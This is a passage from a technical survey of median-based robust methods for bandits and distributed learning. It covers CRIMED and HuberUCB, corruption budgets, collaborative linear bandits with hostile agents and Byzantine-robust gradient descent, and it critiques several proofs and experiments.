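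The algorithm accepts an arm once no other surviving arm appears able to beat it by a tolerance α or more on all objectives. It holds back accepted arms that it may still need to eliminate others, and stops at the latest when all sampling margins are below α/4. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm it returns is within 2D + α of the Pareto set. It may miss a member of the set, but only if it returns another arm that is at most 2D worse on each objective. No algorithm can guarantee a precision better than 2D in general, because the adversary can lower one arm by D on every objective and raise another by D.

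For sub-Gaussian rewards, the number of pulls is at most of order

(1/(1/2 − ε)²) (k/α²) log(mk/(αδ)),

where m is the number of objectives. The formula for D in this case is very loose. It gives 2.45σ at ε = 0.1, compared with 0.14σ for Gaussian rewards, and is still 2.35σ at ε = 0, because it also has to cover distributions with no probability near the median.

Bozgan and Tekin compared their algorithm with a mean-based one that Auer and colleagues designed for clean rewards. They ran three experiments with two objectives each:

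- Ten artificial arms had Gaussian rewards with standard deviation 0.1 and medians drawn at random between 0 and 10. The adversary used a contamination value of −1 for arms in the Pareto set and 1 for the others.
- Sixteen groups of compiler settings differed in speed and memory use, with contamination values of −10 and 10.
- Eleven insulin doses in a diabetes simulator had to bring a patient's blood glucose close to 140 mg/dL after 90 and 180 minutes. Random contamination stood for stress, lack of sleep and exercise.

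The median-based algorithm met the accuracy requirements in every run. The table shows its average number of pulls in the first experiment and the mean-based algorithm's success rates in all three.

| ε | Pulls, medians, artificial arms | Success, means, artificial arms | Success, means, compilers | Success, means, insulin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 654 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 2,565 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
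| 0.1 | 2,704 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 3,580 | 100% | 70% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 5,187 | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 13,554 | 10% | 90% | 10% |

The success rates in the compiler experiment are weak evidence because the requirements for success were too easy to meet. The experiment used the loose formula for D with σ = 0.2, so at ε = 0.1 an arm passed if it was within 1.08 of the Pareto set on the normalized objectives. With any contamination, the mean-based algorithm returned none of the truly Pareto-optimal settings, yet it passed in at least 70 per cent of runs.

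The insulin experiment is more convincing. At ε = 0.4, the mean-based algorithm stopped after an average of 29 pulls, fewer than three per dose, and was usually wrong. The median-based algorithm took about 26,800 pulls and succeeded every time. But the experiment had only ten runs at each level of contamination, and ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

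## Earning reward while observations are corrupted

A clinic that treats patients while learning which of three drugs works best can't count only the number of tests. Every patient who receives an inferior drug is a loss, even if the clinic finds the best one in the end. Regret measures this loss. If the mean of arm a is Δₐ below the best one and an algorithm pulls it Nₐ times in T rounds, the expected regret is

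Σ Δₐ E[Nₐ].

Agrawal and colleagues study a version in which the learner always earns the true reward, but with probability ε observes a false value of any size instead. For example, a clerk's error in a patient's file does not change whether the patient recovered. False values therefore reduce the learner's reward only by leading the algorithm to choose the wrong arm.

### From averages to medians

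The standard method for clean rewards is the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule. In each round, it computes an upper confidence limit for every arm, usually the arm's average reward plus a margin proportional to √(log T/n) after n pulls, and pulls the arm with the highest limit. An arm can have a high limit because its rewards have been good or because it has had few pulls. If the arm is poor, a few more pulls shrink its margin and the rule switches to another arm. The regret is of order Σ (1/Δₐ) log T. For A arms, it is also at most of order √(AT), up to logarithmic factors, whatever the gaps Δₐ are. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

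A few false values can make this rule fail. Suppose three arms have true means of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and 1 per cent of the observations are false, with values around 10 for the two inferior arms and −20 for the best one. The averages then tend to 0.89, 0.99 and 0.79. The best arm has the lowest average, so the rule settles on the second arm and loses 0.1 in almost every round. Its regret is linear, meaning it grows in proportion to T. A deliberate attacker can cause linear regret with even less corruption. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) cites a 2018 result by Jun and colleagues that this can happen once the total corruption exceeds order log T.

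Using medians with a wider margin repairs the rule. For Gaussian rewards with standard deviation 1, the upper limit for an arm with median M after n pulls can be

M + Φ⁻¹((1/2 + t)/(1 − ε)), with t = √(log T/n).

By the direct count, the chance that an arm's median is off by more than this margin in a given direction is at most 1/T² for each n. Adding up these chances over all n shows that such errors cause at most about two extra pulls of each inferior arm on average. Otherwise, the best arm's limit is at least its true mean, and arm a's limit is at most two margins above its own. The rule then pulls arm a only while the margin is at least Δₐ/2, so the number of pulls is at most about

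log T / ((1 − ε)Φ(Δₐ/2) − 1/2)².

This requires the expression in the outer brackets to be positive, which means that the gap must exceed twice the median's bias.

*Optimal Regret for Single Index Bandits* (2026) uses the same argument for averages that may be off by a fixed amount s, and bounds the number of pulls by order log T/(Δₐ − 2s)². Its rule leaves s out of the margin, which makes no difference when all arms have the same bias, because adding a constant to every limit does not change their order.

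The median's margin is infinite until n exceeds log T/(1/2 − ε)², so the rule pulls every arm that many times before comparing them. With ε = 0.1 and T = 10,000, this takes 58 pulls per arm.

### The smallest possible regret

Two Gaussian arms with standard deviation 1 can produce identical observations if their means differ by at most

Δ_min = 2Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

If an inferior arm is this close to the best one, no algorithm can guarantee logarithmic regret. (The introduction to the CRIMED paper misprints this threshold in a form that is negative, but its Lemma 2 has the correct one.)

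For larger gaps, Agrawal and colleagues prove a lower bound for every algorithm that is "uniformly good", meaning that its expected number of pulls of inferior arms grows more slowly than any power of T, on every problem and under every contamination. For each inferior arm, the worst contamination forces such an algorithm to make at least about

log T / K_ε(Δₐ)

pulls when T is large. Here K_ε(Δ) is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between contaminated versions of two Gaussians whose means are Δ apart. This divergence is the average evidence, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, that one observation provides for the true distribution over the other.

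Arm a might be slightly better than the apparent best arm, in which case the algorithm would have to pull arm a almost all the time. The algorithm must therefore keep the probability of wrongly dismissing arm a to about 1/T. This takes about log T of evidence, and each pull of arm a provides K_ε(Δₐ) on average.

For clean data, K₀(Δ) = Δ²/2. To reduce the evidence, the adversary puts false values where the two densities differ most, so that their ratio always stays between some c < 1 and 1/c. The value of c follows from

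cΦ(Δ/2 − log(1/c)/Δ) + Φ(Δ/2 + log(1/c)/Δ) = 1/(1 − ε).

When the gap is Δ_min, c is 1 and the ratio is 1 everywhere, so an observation provides no evidence. The table gives the number of pulls of the worse arm, as a multiple of log T, for two arms with a gap of 0.5.

| ε | Δ_min | Lower bound | Guarantee of the median rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 103 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 10 | 116 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 22 | 211 |
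| 0.1 | 0.28 | 76 | 663 |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 1,550 | 12,600 |
| 0.17 | 0.52 | infinite | none |

The guarantee for the median rule is 8 to 13 times the lower bound, so a better algorithm or a sharper analysis might narrow the gap.

Contamination also makes very bad arms harder to rule out. With clean data, the number of pulls needed falls like 1/Δ², but with false values K_ε(Δ) never exceeds (1 − 2ε) log((1 − ε)/ε), because the adversary can draw each arm's false values from the other arm's true distribution. At ε = 0.4 this limit is 0.081, so an arm needs at least about 12 log T pulls however bad it is.

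### The CRIMED algorithm

CRIMED adapts IMED, an algorithm for clean rewards that Honda and Takemura published in 2015. Let Mₐ be the median of arm a's observations and M* the highest median. After pulling each arm a fixed number of times, N_min, the algorithm repeats these steps until round T:

1. Give the arm with the highest median the index log N, where N is its number of pulls so far.
2. Give every other arm the index Nₐ K_ε(M* − Mₐ + Δ_min) + log Nₐ.
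3. Pull the arm with the lowest index.

The product in step 2 estimates the evidence against arm a. The formula adds Δ_min because the worst contamination raises one median and lowers the other, which shrinks the apparent gap by exactly Δ_min. Once the leading arm has had nearly all the pulls, its index is about log T, and the algorithm returns to arm a only while the evidence against it is below log T. This gives the number of pulls in the lower bound.

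The proof uses the CRIMED median theorem to control errors in the medians. The probability that an inferior arm's median is misleading falls exponentially with the number of pulls, so these errors add only a lower-order term. Errors in the best arm's median are more harmful. If the best arm has had n pulls and the apparent evidence against it is k per pull, the algorithm doesn't pull it again until the leader has had ne^(nk) pulls. This wait can be exponentially long, so the proof needs the probability of such an error to fall even faster.

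The theorem shows this only for small errors, because the confidence it can guarantee is limited at each sample size. The proof therefore requires enough initial pulls of each arm to make a large error unlikely throughout the run. With ε = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the paper's formula for N_min gives 110 pulls per arm.

### Too few forced pulls

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that CRIMED attains the lower bound exactly as T goes to infinity, for any ε below one half. However, their proof sets N_min too low. The proof requires T²e^(−N_min δ²/s²) to remain small, where s is the spread factor in the median theorem and δ is a tolerance that slowly goes to zero. N_min must therefore be at least of order log T forced pulls, but the paper's formula for it grows more slowly.

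The theorem fails as a result. At ε = 0.01, the evidence against an arm can be as high as 4.5 per pull. If most of the best arm's first (log T)/4.5 observations are false and very low, its index exceeds log T. The leader's index never does, so the algorithm never pulls the best arm again. This happens with probability about T^(−0.36), so the expected regret is at least about T^0.64, far more than log T. N_min prevents this at any practical horizon, since at T = 10,000 it is 110 while (log T)/4.5 is 2. But the theorem is about the limit as T grows, and (log T)/4.5 eventually exceeds N_min.

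Forcing a large enough multiple of log T pulls would restore logarithmic regret, but it is unclear whether the algorithm could still match the constant in the lower bound.

The CRIMED paper suggests that forced exploration may be needed only for the proof, and it also tests CRIMED*, a version that starts with a single pull of each arm. The same calculation shows that starting with so few pulls is risky. Suppose one of the best arm's first two observations is about −20. The median of the two is their average, about −9.5, and the arm's index is 2 × 4.5 + log 2 = 9.7. Over 10,000 rounds the leader's index cannot exceed 9.2, so CRIMED* never returns to the best arm. With 1 per cent contamination, this happens in about 2 per cent of runs.

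### Three arms and three kinds of outlier

The simulations use Gaussian arms with means 0.8, 0.9 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. They use ε = 0.01 and run for 10,000 rounds, with 100 repetitions. The false values come from three sources.

| False values for the three arms | Means of the observations | Methods with linear regret |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, centred at 1, 1 and 0.8 | 0.80, 0.90, 1.00 | none |
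| Gaussian, centred at 10, 10 and −20 | 0.89, 0.99, 0.79 | IMED with means |
| Cauchy, centred at 10, 10 and −20 | do not exist | IMED with means |

CRIMED, CRIMED* and an earlier robust UCB rule had logarithmic regret in all three settings. The two versions of CRIMED performed about equally well, and both had lower regret than the UCB rule.

The gaps easily satisfy the theoretical condition. Divided by the standard deviation, they are 0.2 and 0.4, while Δ_min is 0.025 at ε = 0.01. At T = 10,000, the lower bound's formula gives a regret of about 102 under the worst contamination and 69 for clean rewards. Always pulling the second arm, which has a gap of 0.1 in the original units, gives a regret of 1,000.

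The smaller gap is almost eight times the threshold, so the experiment provides little evidence about difficult cases. It does not test corruption fractions near one half, although the paper presents handling them as CRIMED's main advantage over earlier methods. Its outliers are extreme or harmless, whereas the most damaging false values lie within the normal range of the rewards. A single horizon of 10,000 rounds cannot confirm the constant in front of log T. The plots show the mean and a band containing 90 per cent of the runs, so a failure in 2 per cent of the runs would raise the mean by only about 20 and would not appear in the band.

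In another experiment, the smallest gap between arms is closer to the threshold. The arms are centred at 0.6, 0.8 and 1, but 10 per cent of the true rewards come from a second Gaussian centred at 3. The modified algorithm treats these rewards as corrupted too, so it uses a larger ε. This gives a threshold of 0.14, while the smallest gap is 0.2. CRIMED* still did better than IMED with means, but the paper's guarantee for such mixtures does not apply here because it requires the second Gaussian to be much closer to the first.

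### Other robust rules

The UCB rule in the comparison is HuberUCB, from *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu, Maillard and Mathieu, 2022). It requires only that the true rewards have a finite variance with a known upper bound. The paper's example is a beekeeper who tries different treatments against varroa mites and counts the dead mites by hand. With about 100 dead mites a week, a Poisson distribution would have a standard deviation of 10. The published counts have a standard deviation above 200, and it is hard to tell how much of this is counting error.

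HuberUCB estimates each arm's mean with Huber's estimator, a compromise between the mean and the median. Its regret is logarithmic and of the best possible order when the gaps between arms are not too large. Recomputing the estimate from all the data in every round is slow, so a second version recomputes it only when the number of observations reaches a power of two and uses a quick approximation in between.

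The lower bound of Basu and colleagues replaces the gap Δ with Δ(1 − ε) − 2εσ. This quantity can be positive even when logarithmic regret is impossible. At ε = 0.1, it is positive for any gap above 0.22σ, but contamination can make even two Gaussian arms indistinguishable if their gap is at most 0.28σ.

In 2019 Kapoor, Patel and Kar replaced the mean in the UCB rule with the median, for sub-Gaussian rewards and false values of limited size. Guan, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack*, explain why this fails when false values can be arbitrarily large. If the best arm's first observation is −1,000 and the margin after n observations is √(4 log t/n) in round t, the arm's upper confidence bound stays negative until log t reaches 250,000. In practice the rule never selects the arm again, so it has linear regret with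 probability at least ε.

Guan and colleagues propose two remedies. One is a median-based UCB rule that adds pulls to keep every arm's count above a multiple of log t. The other usually pulls the arm with the highest median, but with probability proportional to 1/t it pulls a random arm, which also gives each arm order log T pulls. Both have logarithmic regret if the attack probability is below Φ(Δ/(4σ)) − 1/2, where Δ is the smallest gap. For a gap of 0.5σ this limit is 0.05, although the wider median margin described above works for attack probabilities up to 0.165.

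They tested these rules on ten Gaussian arms with means 2, 4, …, 20 and standard deviation 1, over 100,000 rounds and 20 repetitions. In each round, with probability 0.125 or 0.3, an attacker subtracted up to 1,800 from the best arm's reward or added up to 1,800 to another arm's. Only the two new rules had logarithmic regret. The plain median rule, mean-based UCB and a method designed for heavy-tailed rewards all failed. Rules that trimmed from each end a share of the observations equal to the attack probability also did much worse, probably because the actual share of false values is often slightly higher than that probability.

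The theoretical guarantee does not cover these results. For these arms, it holds only up to an attack probability of 0.19, and even at 0.125 it requires about 450 log t forced pulls per arm, whereas the experiment used 4 log t. The new rules also found the best of five radio channels within 2,000 rounds in a hardware test with a jammer.

Newer work extends robust estimates to more structured problems. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) uses Huber's loss for rewards that depend linearly on known features and have both heavy tails and adversarial errors. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) studies random contamination in reinforcement learning, where actions also affect future states. It uses a trimmed mean and needs ε as an input. In February 2026, *Truly Adapting to Adversarial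 Constraints in Constrained MABs* still cited CRIMED and HuberUCB as the recent results on unbounded contamination.

### A fixed budget of corruption

Much of the literature instead limits total corruption to a budget C. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026), for example, an adversary who sees the chosen action can change each observed reward by at most 1, and the changes can total at most C. As with CRIMED, regret is calculated from the true rewards.

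The problem is easier when the total corruption is limited to a budget C, because corruption can then shift the average of n observations by at most C/n, which shrinks as data accumulate. A UCB rule that is given C and adds C/n to its margin pulls an inferior arm with gap Δ on the order of (log T)/Δ² + C/Δ times, so its regret from that arm is on the order of (log T)/Δ + C. This holds for any positive gap, and the rule can use the average instead of the median.

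Such a bound is of little use under random contamination, because the total corruption grows with T. In the simulation with outliers around −20, an algorithm that mostly pulls the best arm receives about 100 false values, each about 21 too low. The total corruption is then about 2,100, more than the 2,000 the algorithm would lose by pulling the worst arm in every round.

Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption*, apply the budget model to recommendations. A website shows a list of items, and the user reads from the top and clicks the first attractive one. Fake users can falsify the clicks, and each round with false clicks uses up one unit of the budget. The algorithm estimates each item's click probability in four steps:

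1. Collect at least 10C observations of the item, so that at most a tenth are false.
2. Divide them at random into small blocks and take the median of each block, which is 1 if most of its observations are clicks and 0 otherwise.
3. Average the block medians.
4. Find the click probability that would produce this average in clean data.

This is a mean of medians, the reverse of the median of means. Step 4 is necessary because the median of 0s and 1s is a biased estimate of their mean.

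When C is unknown, the algorithm runs versions for C = 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, dropping those that perform poorly. For K items, the paper gives a regret of order KC + (K log T)/Δ. The proof relies on block medians being reliable as long as most observations in each block are clean, but this does not hold for clicks. Suppose an item has 400 clicks in 1,000 observations and C = 100. An adversary who turns 100 non-clicks into clicks makes it look exactly like an item with a click probability of 0.5, and no estimator can correct for this. This leaves an error of order C/n, which a valid proof would have to include in the margin, as the mean-based rule does.

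Ghaffari and colleagues tested the algorithm on restaurant, film and music data, with lists of ten items and 40,000 rounds. The adversary reversed all observed clicks in up to 25 per cent of the rounds. On the restaurant and film data, the algorithm had the lowest regret at every corruption level from 5 to 25 per cent. On the music data, another robust method did slightly better once corruption reached 20 per cent.

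However, the tests do not confirm the theory. At 5 per cent corruption C is 2,000, so step 1 requires 20,000 observations of each of the 529 restaurants, or more than 10 million in total. Showing ten-item lists for 40,000 rounds provides at most 400,000 observations, too few to complete step 1. The adversary also placed all the corrupted rounds at the start, which favours algorithms that recover quickly over those that can withstand corruption at any time.

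Not knowing the budget can also hurt performance. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) proves this for a seller who sets prices and needs a high-probability guarantee. In its example, only prices above 1/2 can reveal whether the feedback is corrupted, but each of them costs the seller 1/2 if the feedback is clean. A seller who keeps regret very low on clean data therefore tries too few of these prices to detect the corruption.

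## Medians across machines: collaborative bandits and distributed training

Robots exploring the same building, diners reviewing the same restaurants and phones jointly training a model all send reports to a central server. If some participants are hostile or broken, their whole reports are false, and ε is the share of such participants. Computer scientists call them Byzantine, meaning they may send anything, know everything about the system and coordinate with one another.

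The server has an advantage over a single learner. In the bandit problems of the last two sections, a fraction ε of an arm's rewards could be false however often the algorithm pulled it, so the median's bias never shrank. Here an honest participant's report summarizes only clean observations, and its standard deviation s falls as the participant collects more of them. With many reports the median's bias is at most b(ε)s, or about 1.25εs for small ε, so it falls too. (Hostile participants cannot delete honest reports, so the bias is the one for random contamination.)

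### One bandit, many agents

*Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents* (Mitra, Adibi and colleagues, 2022) uses this advantage in a linear bandit. Each arm is a known vector a with d entries, and its expected reward is the inner product ⟨θ, a⟩ with an unknown vector θ, so pulling one arm also gives information about the others. M agents, εM of them hostile, face the same θ and the same K arms. The noise in each reward is Gaussian with standard deviation 1.

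The algorithm works in phases with a target precision h, which starts at 1/2 and halves after every phase. Each phase has five steps:

1. The server plans about d log(1/δ)/h² pulls, where δ is the failure probability for one arm in this phase. It spreads them over the surviving arms so that the data determine all the payoffs about equally well.
2. Each agent makes 1/M of the planned pulls of every arm and fits θ to its own rewards by least squares.
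3. Each agent sends its fitted vector to the server. A hostile agent can send any vector.
4. For each surviving arm, the server computes the payoff that each agent's vector implies, and takes the median of these M numbers.
5. The server drops every arm whose median is more than 2γ below the highest one, where γ is proportional to (1 + ε√M)h.

A least-squares fit equals θ plus a weighted sum of the noise terms in the agent's rewards. The weights depend only on the plan, which the server fixes before the phase begins. The payoff estimated from an honest agent's vector is therefore the true payoff plus a weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables, and this sum is Gaussian with mean 0. All honest agents follow the same plan, so their estimates for a given arm have the same variance. For each arm, the server has M samples, and all but εM of them are independent draws from one Gaussian centred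 on the arm's true payoff.

The width γ follows from the usual bound for the median, a constant times (ε + √(log(1/δ)/M))s. With the planned number of pulls, s is at most h√(2M/log(1/δ)). Substituting this into the bound gives a sampling error of order h and a bias of at most order ε√M h. The factor √M arises because each agent makes only 1/M of the pulls, so a single report is much noisier than the pooled data and hostile reports can move the median further. At ε = 0.05, the factor 1 + ε√M is 1.5 for 100 agents and 6 for 10,000.

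### Why the server does not estimate θ first

An appendix to the paper shows that the regret bound can be larger if the algorithm first combines the agents' vectors into one robust estimate of θ and computes all payoffs from it. That estimate has to be accurate in every direction at once, and with the estimator of Dalalyan and Minasyan the width becomes proportional to (√d + ε√(M log(1/ε)))h. The paper's algorithm needs accuracy only in the directions of the surviving arms, and covering K directions adds only log K to the number of pulls. With d = 100, M = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, estimating θ first would roughly triple the regret bound, ignoring constants.

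Another option is to take the median of the agents' average rewards for each arm they pulled, then fit θ to these medians. The errors of the medians are neither Gaussian nor independent across arms, since hostile agents can coordinate them. Mitra and colleagues therefore have to assume in their proof that the errors all add up, which again introduces a factor of √d. They do not know whether a better analysis could avoid it.

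They do estimate the vector first when the reward is a nonlinear function of ⟨θ, a⟩, as in a model of click probabilities. The median of payoffs is hard to extend to that case, and the regret bound includes the extra √d in its sampling term.

### Confidence with few agents

The algorithm divides its total failure probability among all arms and phases, so δ can easily be one in a million. With few agents, Hoeffding's inequality cannot reach that level of confidence. For ten agents, one of them hostile, it gives no finite margin. Yet Mitra and colleagues' lemma on medians has no condition on M, and they state it without proof as a standard result.

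The lemma does hold for small M, by the same thin-tail argument that Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy use. The median of the ten reports can be more than 2.41s too high only if at least five reports are that high, including at least four of the nine honest ones. Each honest report is that high with probability 0.8 per cent, and there are 126 ways to choose four reports from nine. The probability is therefore at most 126 × 0.0079⁴, or about one in two million. Including errors in the other direction doubles this to about one in a million.

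The number of pulls is also proportional to log(1/δ), so in this example s is at most 1.2h and the median is within 2.9h of the true payoff. A smaller δ requires a larger multiple of s but also makes s smaller, and the two effects cancel up to a constant. For 100 agents, five of them hostile, Hoeffding's inequality does work and gives a similar margin of 3.2h.

This argument requires the number of hostile agents to be fixed. If each agent were hostile with probability ε, they could be in the majority by chance, which would limit the confidence as it does under random contamination.

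The lemma also wrongly uses one constant for every ε below one half. If 5,000 of 10,001 agents are hostile, they can make the median equal to the highest honest report, which is typically about 3.7s too high. This error grows without limit as the number of agents increases, while the lemma's bound does not. The constant must therefore increase as ε approaches one half.

For nonlinear rewards, the paper does state a minimum for the number of agents M, which must exceed log(160K²T²/δ), where T is the number of rounds and δ is now the failure probability for the whole run. With K = 50 arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, this means at least 44 agents. The fraction ε must also be below 0.28.

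### Regret with and without hostile agents

An arm that survives into a phase is at most 8γ worse than the best one, except with small probability. When h halves, the number of pulls quadruples and the possible loss per pull halves, so the regret doubles from one phase to the next and the last phase dominates. For each honest agent, the total is of order

(ε + 1/√M)√(dT),

up to logarithmic factors. An agent that ignores the server and learns alone has a regret of order √(dT).

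At ε = 0.05, the factor in front is 0.15 with 100 agents, compared with 0.1 if none were hostile. With 10,000 agents it is 0.06, compared with 0.01. Five hostile agents among 100 raise the bound by half, while 500 among 10,000 make it six times as large. The two terms are equal at M = 1/ε², or 400 agents. Beyond that, adding agents helps little, because the factor cannot fall below 0.05.

The regret grows like √T even if two arms are nearly equal. With a single learner and random contamination, the regret grew linearly in T when the arms were too close to tell apart. The agents also communicate rarely. With 100 agents, 50 arms, five dimensions and a million rounds, each agent sends about ten reports.

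Mitra and colleagues also extend the method to arms whose vectors change between rounds, as when a website recommends different articles every day. The regret has the same order, but the agents then have to report their rewards every round.

No algorithm can remove the ε term. The proof uses two bandits with two arms each. The first arm has the same mean in both bandits, while the second arm is slightly worse than the first in one bandit and slightly better in the other. Each agent is hostile with probability ε, and a hostile agent invents all T of its rewards for the second arm. The average of T rewards has a standard deviation of 1/√T, so by the argument with one density for two means, hostile agents can make the records from the two bandits look alike if the second arm's two possible means are 2b(ε)/√T apart.

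The server then chooses the second arm equally often in both bandits, on average. A wrong choice costs b(ε)/√T, so the two regrets add up to b(ε)√T. The larger one is at least half of this, or about 0.63ε√T for small ε, however many agents there are. (The published proof takes cruder steps and arrives at ε√T/8, although the theorem states a constant above 1.)

This lower bound assumes that all agents pull the same arm in each round. It is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of √d because it is derived from a two-armed problem, which cannot capture dependence on the dimension d. Whether the unavoidable term is ε√T or ε√(dT) remains open.

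In simulations with 50 arms in five dimensions, hostile agents subtracted 5 from high rewards and added 5 to low ones. With a tenth of the agents hostile, a version of the algorithm that averaged the reports had linear regret, while the median version did not. The median version's regret fell as the number of agents rose from 20 to 80, and with 100 agents it rose with ε, as the theory predicts. The median version also withstood a second attack, in which the hostile agents chose vectors that made the average of all reports equal to −θ, so that the worst arm appeared to be the best.

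*Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) studies ordinary bandits without a server, where agents exchange results with their neighbours. Each agent discards the most extreme reports for an arm and averages the rest. Any hostile report included in the average lies within the range of the honest ones, because the agent has discarded one honest report below it and one above it.

### Gradient descent with a median

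Distributed training has the same structure, with gradients in place of payoffs. A model has d adjustable parameters, and a loss function measures how badly it fits the data. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. In distributed training, each of M machines holds n data points. In every round, each machine computes the gradient on its own data and the server averages the results, so a single hostile machine can move the average anywhere.

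Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, replaced the average with a coordinate-wise median, meaning that the server takes a separate median for each of the d parameters. They proved that the distance to the best parameters shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a level of order

V(ε/√n + √(d log(nM)/(nM)) + S/n).

This leaves out constants and some terms inside the logarithm. V² bounds the total variance of the gradient at one data point, and S bounds the absolute skewness, E|X − μ|³/σ³, of each coordinate of that gradient.

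The first two terms are the bias and the sampling error of a median of M reports, each with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n. The third is the error from skewness, which the median of means also has when each machine's n data points are treated as one batch. Adding machines does not reduce this term. When 60,000 data points are spread over 40 machines, 1/n is 0.0007 and 1/√(nM) is 0.004, so skewness matters little. With 6,000 machines holding ten points each, 1/n is 0.1 and skewness can dominate the error.

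The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and, on average over the data, strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction. For smooth losses that are not strongly convex, such as those of neural networks, Yin and colleagues prove only that the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient is about as small as the error above.

The machines use the same data in every round, so the errors in different rounds depend on one another, and hostile machines can exploit this. The proof therefore shows that the median gradient is accurate at all possible parameter values at once. That is why d appears in the sampling error, and also in a condition on the number of machines:

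ε + √(d log(nM)/(M(1 − ε))) + 0.47S/√n < 1/2,

with the same terms left out of the logarithm.

For a linear regression example, the paper bounds S by 480, which would require more than 200,000 data points per machine even if the other two terms were zero. The last step of the proof could take a square root, which would reduce the bound on S to 22 and the requirement to a little over 400 data points per machine.

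Yin and colleagues also analysed a coordinate-wise trimmed mean. Its error bound has no S/n term, so it suits machines with little data, but it requires lighter tails and, unlike the median, a known upper bound on ε.

### Mislabelled digits

The experiments used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Hostile machines trained on reversed labels, with 0 changed to 9, 1 to 8 and so on. In a third test, each machine trained a complete model, the server combined the models once, and the hostile machine's labels were random instead of reversed. The table gives the percentage of test images that the final model classified correctly.

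| Model | Hostile machines | Mean, no attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2 of 40 | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional network | 1 of 10 | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |
| Logistic regression, one round | 1 of 10 | 91.8 | 83.7 | 89.0 | not tested |

The median recovered most of the lost accuracy for logistic regression but only about 60 per cent of it for the network. The median was not tested with honest machines alone, so it is unclear how much of the remaining accuracy loss came from the attack and how much from the median's lower accuracy on clean data.

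The theorem does not explain these results. Logistic regression on MNIST has almost 8,000 parameters, and the condition on M would require about 345,000 machines, more than there are training images. The attack was also mild, because the hostile machines computed ordinary gradients from wrong labels, not gradients designed to do as much damage as possible.

### What dimension costs

The bias of a coordinate-wise median grows like √d, because a hostile machine can report values that are too high in all d coordinates at once. At ε = 0.1 and d = 10,000, the median can be 14s from the true mean, although each coordinate is off by only 0.14s.

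In the bound of Yin and colleagues, V contains this factor of √d because the variance of the gradient adds up over the coordinates. Their lower bound for any algorithm is of order ε/√n + √(d/(nM)), with no √d in the first term. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that their upper bound can therefore be too large by a factor of √d. Without the assumption on skewness, the error of the coordinate-wise median grows to order √(εd), while the best possible order is √ε.

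Discarding the reports furthest from the others does not remove the √d factor. *Robust mean estimation in high dimensions* (University of Washington, 2025) explains that an honest report with d independent coordinates is about √d s from the mean. Hostile reports can therefore be equally far away without standing out. If they all lie in the same direction, they shift the average by about ε√d s.

Tukey's median avoids the problem by considering every direction. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the samples on one side of any flat boundary through it, and Tukey's median is the deepest point. In a large dataset, the true mean has a depth of at least 1/2 − ε, because at least half of the clean samples lie on each side of any boundary through it and the adversary can replace only a fraction ε. If a point is at distance r from the mean, the boundary through it perpendicular to the line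 joining the two has at most a share 1 − Φ(r/s) of clean samples and ε of corrupted ones on its far side. If r is more than Φ⁻¹(1/2 + 2ε)s, the point is less deep than the mean and cannot be Tukey's median.

At ε = 0.1 this limit is 0.52s in any number of dimensions. (The lecture uses 3ε instead of 2ε, which gives 0.84s.) However, computing Tukey's median is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast algorithm for it in high dimensions. *On the robustness to adversarial corruption and to heavy-tailed data* (Depersin and Lecué, 2021) proves similar guarantees for another multivariate median, which also adapts to an unknown covariance, but the exact algorithm it cites is impractical in more than about five dimensions.

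Filtering is a faster alternative that looks for a direction in which the reports vary more than they should and removes the reports that lie far out in it. Examining one direction at a time leaves an error of order ε√log(1/ε). Diakonikolas and colleagues examine logarithmically many directions together, because an uncorrupted sample is unlikely to be far out in many of them at once. For Gaussian samples with known covariance, this reduces the error to about 1.77ε standard deviations, within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

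That guarantee covers an adversary who, like the hostile machines, adds false samples but removes none. For an adversary who also removes samples, there is evidence that no efficient algorithm achieves an error of smaller order than ε√log(1/ε).

All these methods need more samples than dimensions, and here each machine's report is one sample. A network with a million parameters might train on 50 machines. If the M reports are in general position and M is at most d + 1, a hyperplane can separate any one of them from the rest. Every report then has depth 1/M and no point is deeper, so a hostile report is as much a Tukey median as an honest one.

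With few machines, the coordinate-wise median is also closer to optimal than the factor √d suggests. Its sampling error is about 1.25√(d/M)s, and every estimator has a sampling error of at least that order. Its bias is about 1.25ε√d s, which is smaller than the sampling error when M is below 1/ε². With 40 machines and ε = 0.05, for example, no method could reduce the worst-case error in a single round by more than a constant factor.

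### Small shifts in the same direction

The bias matters more over many rounds. If the machines use fresh data each time, their sampling errors point in different directions and largely cancel, but hostile machines can push the median in the same direction every round.

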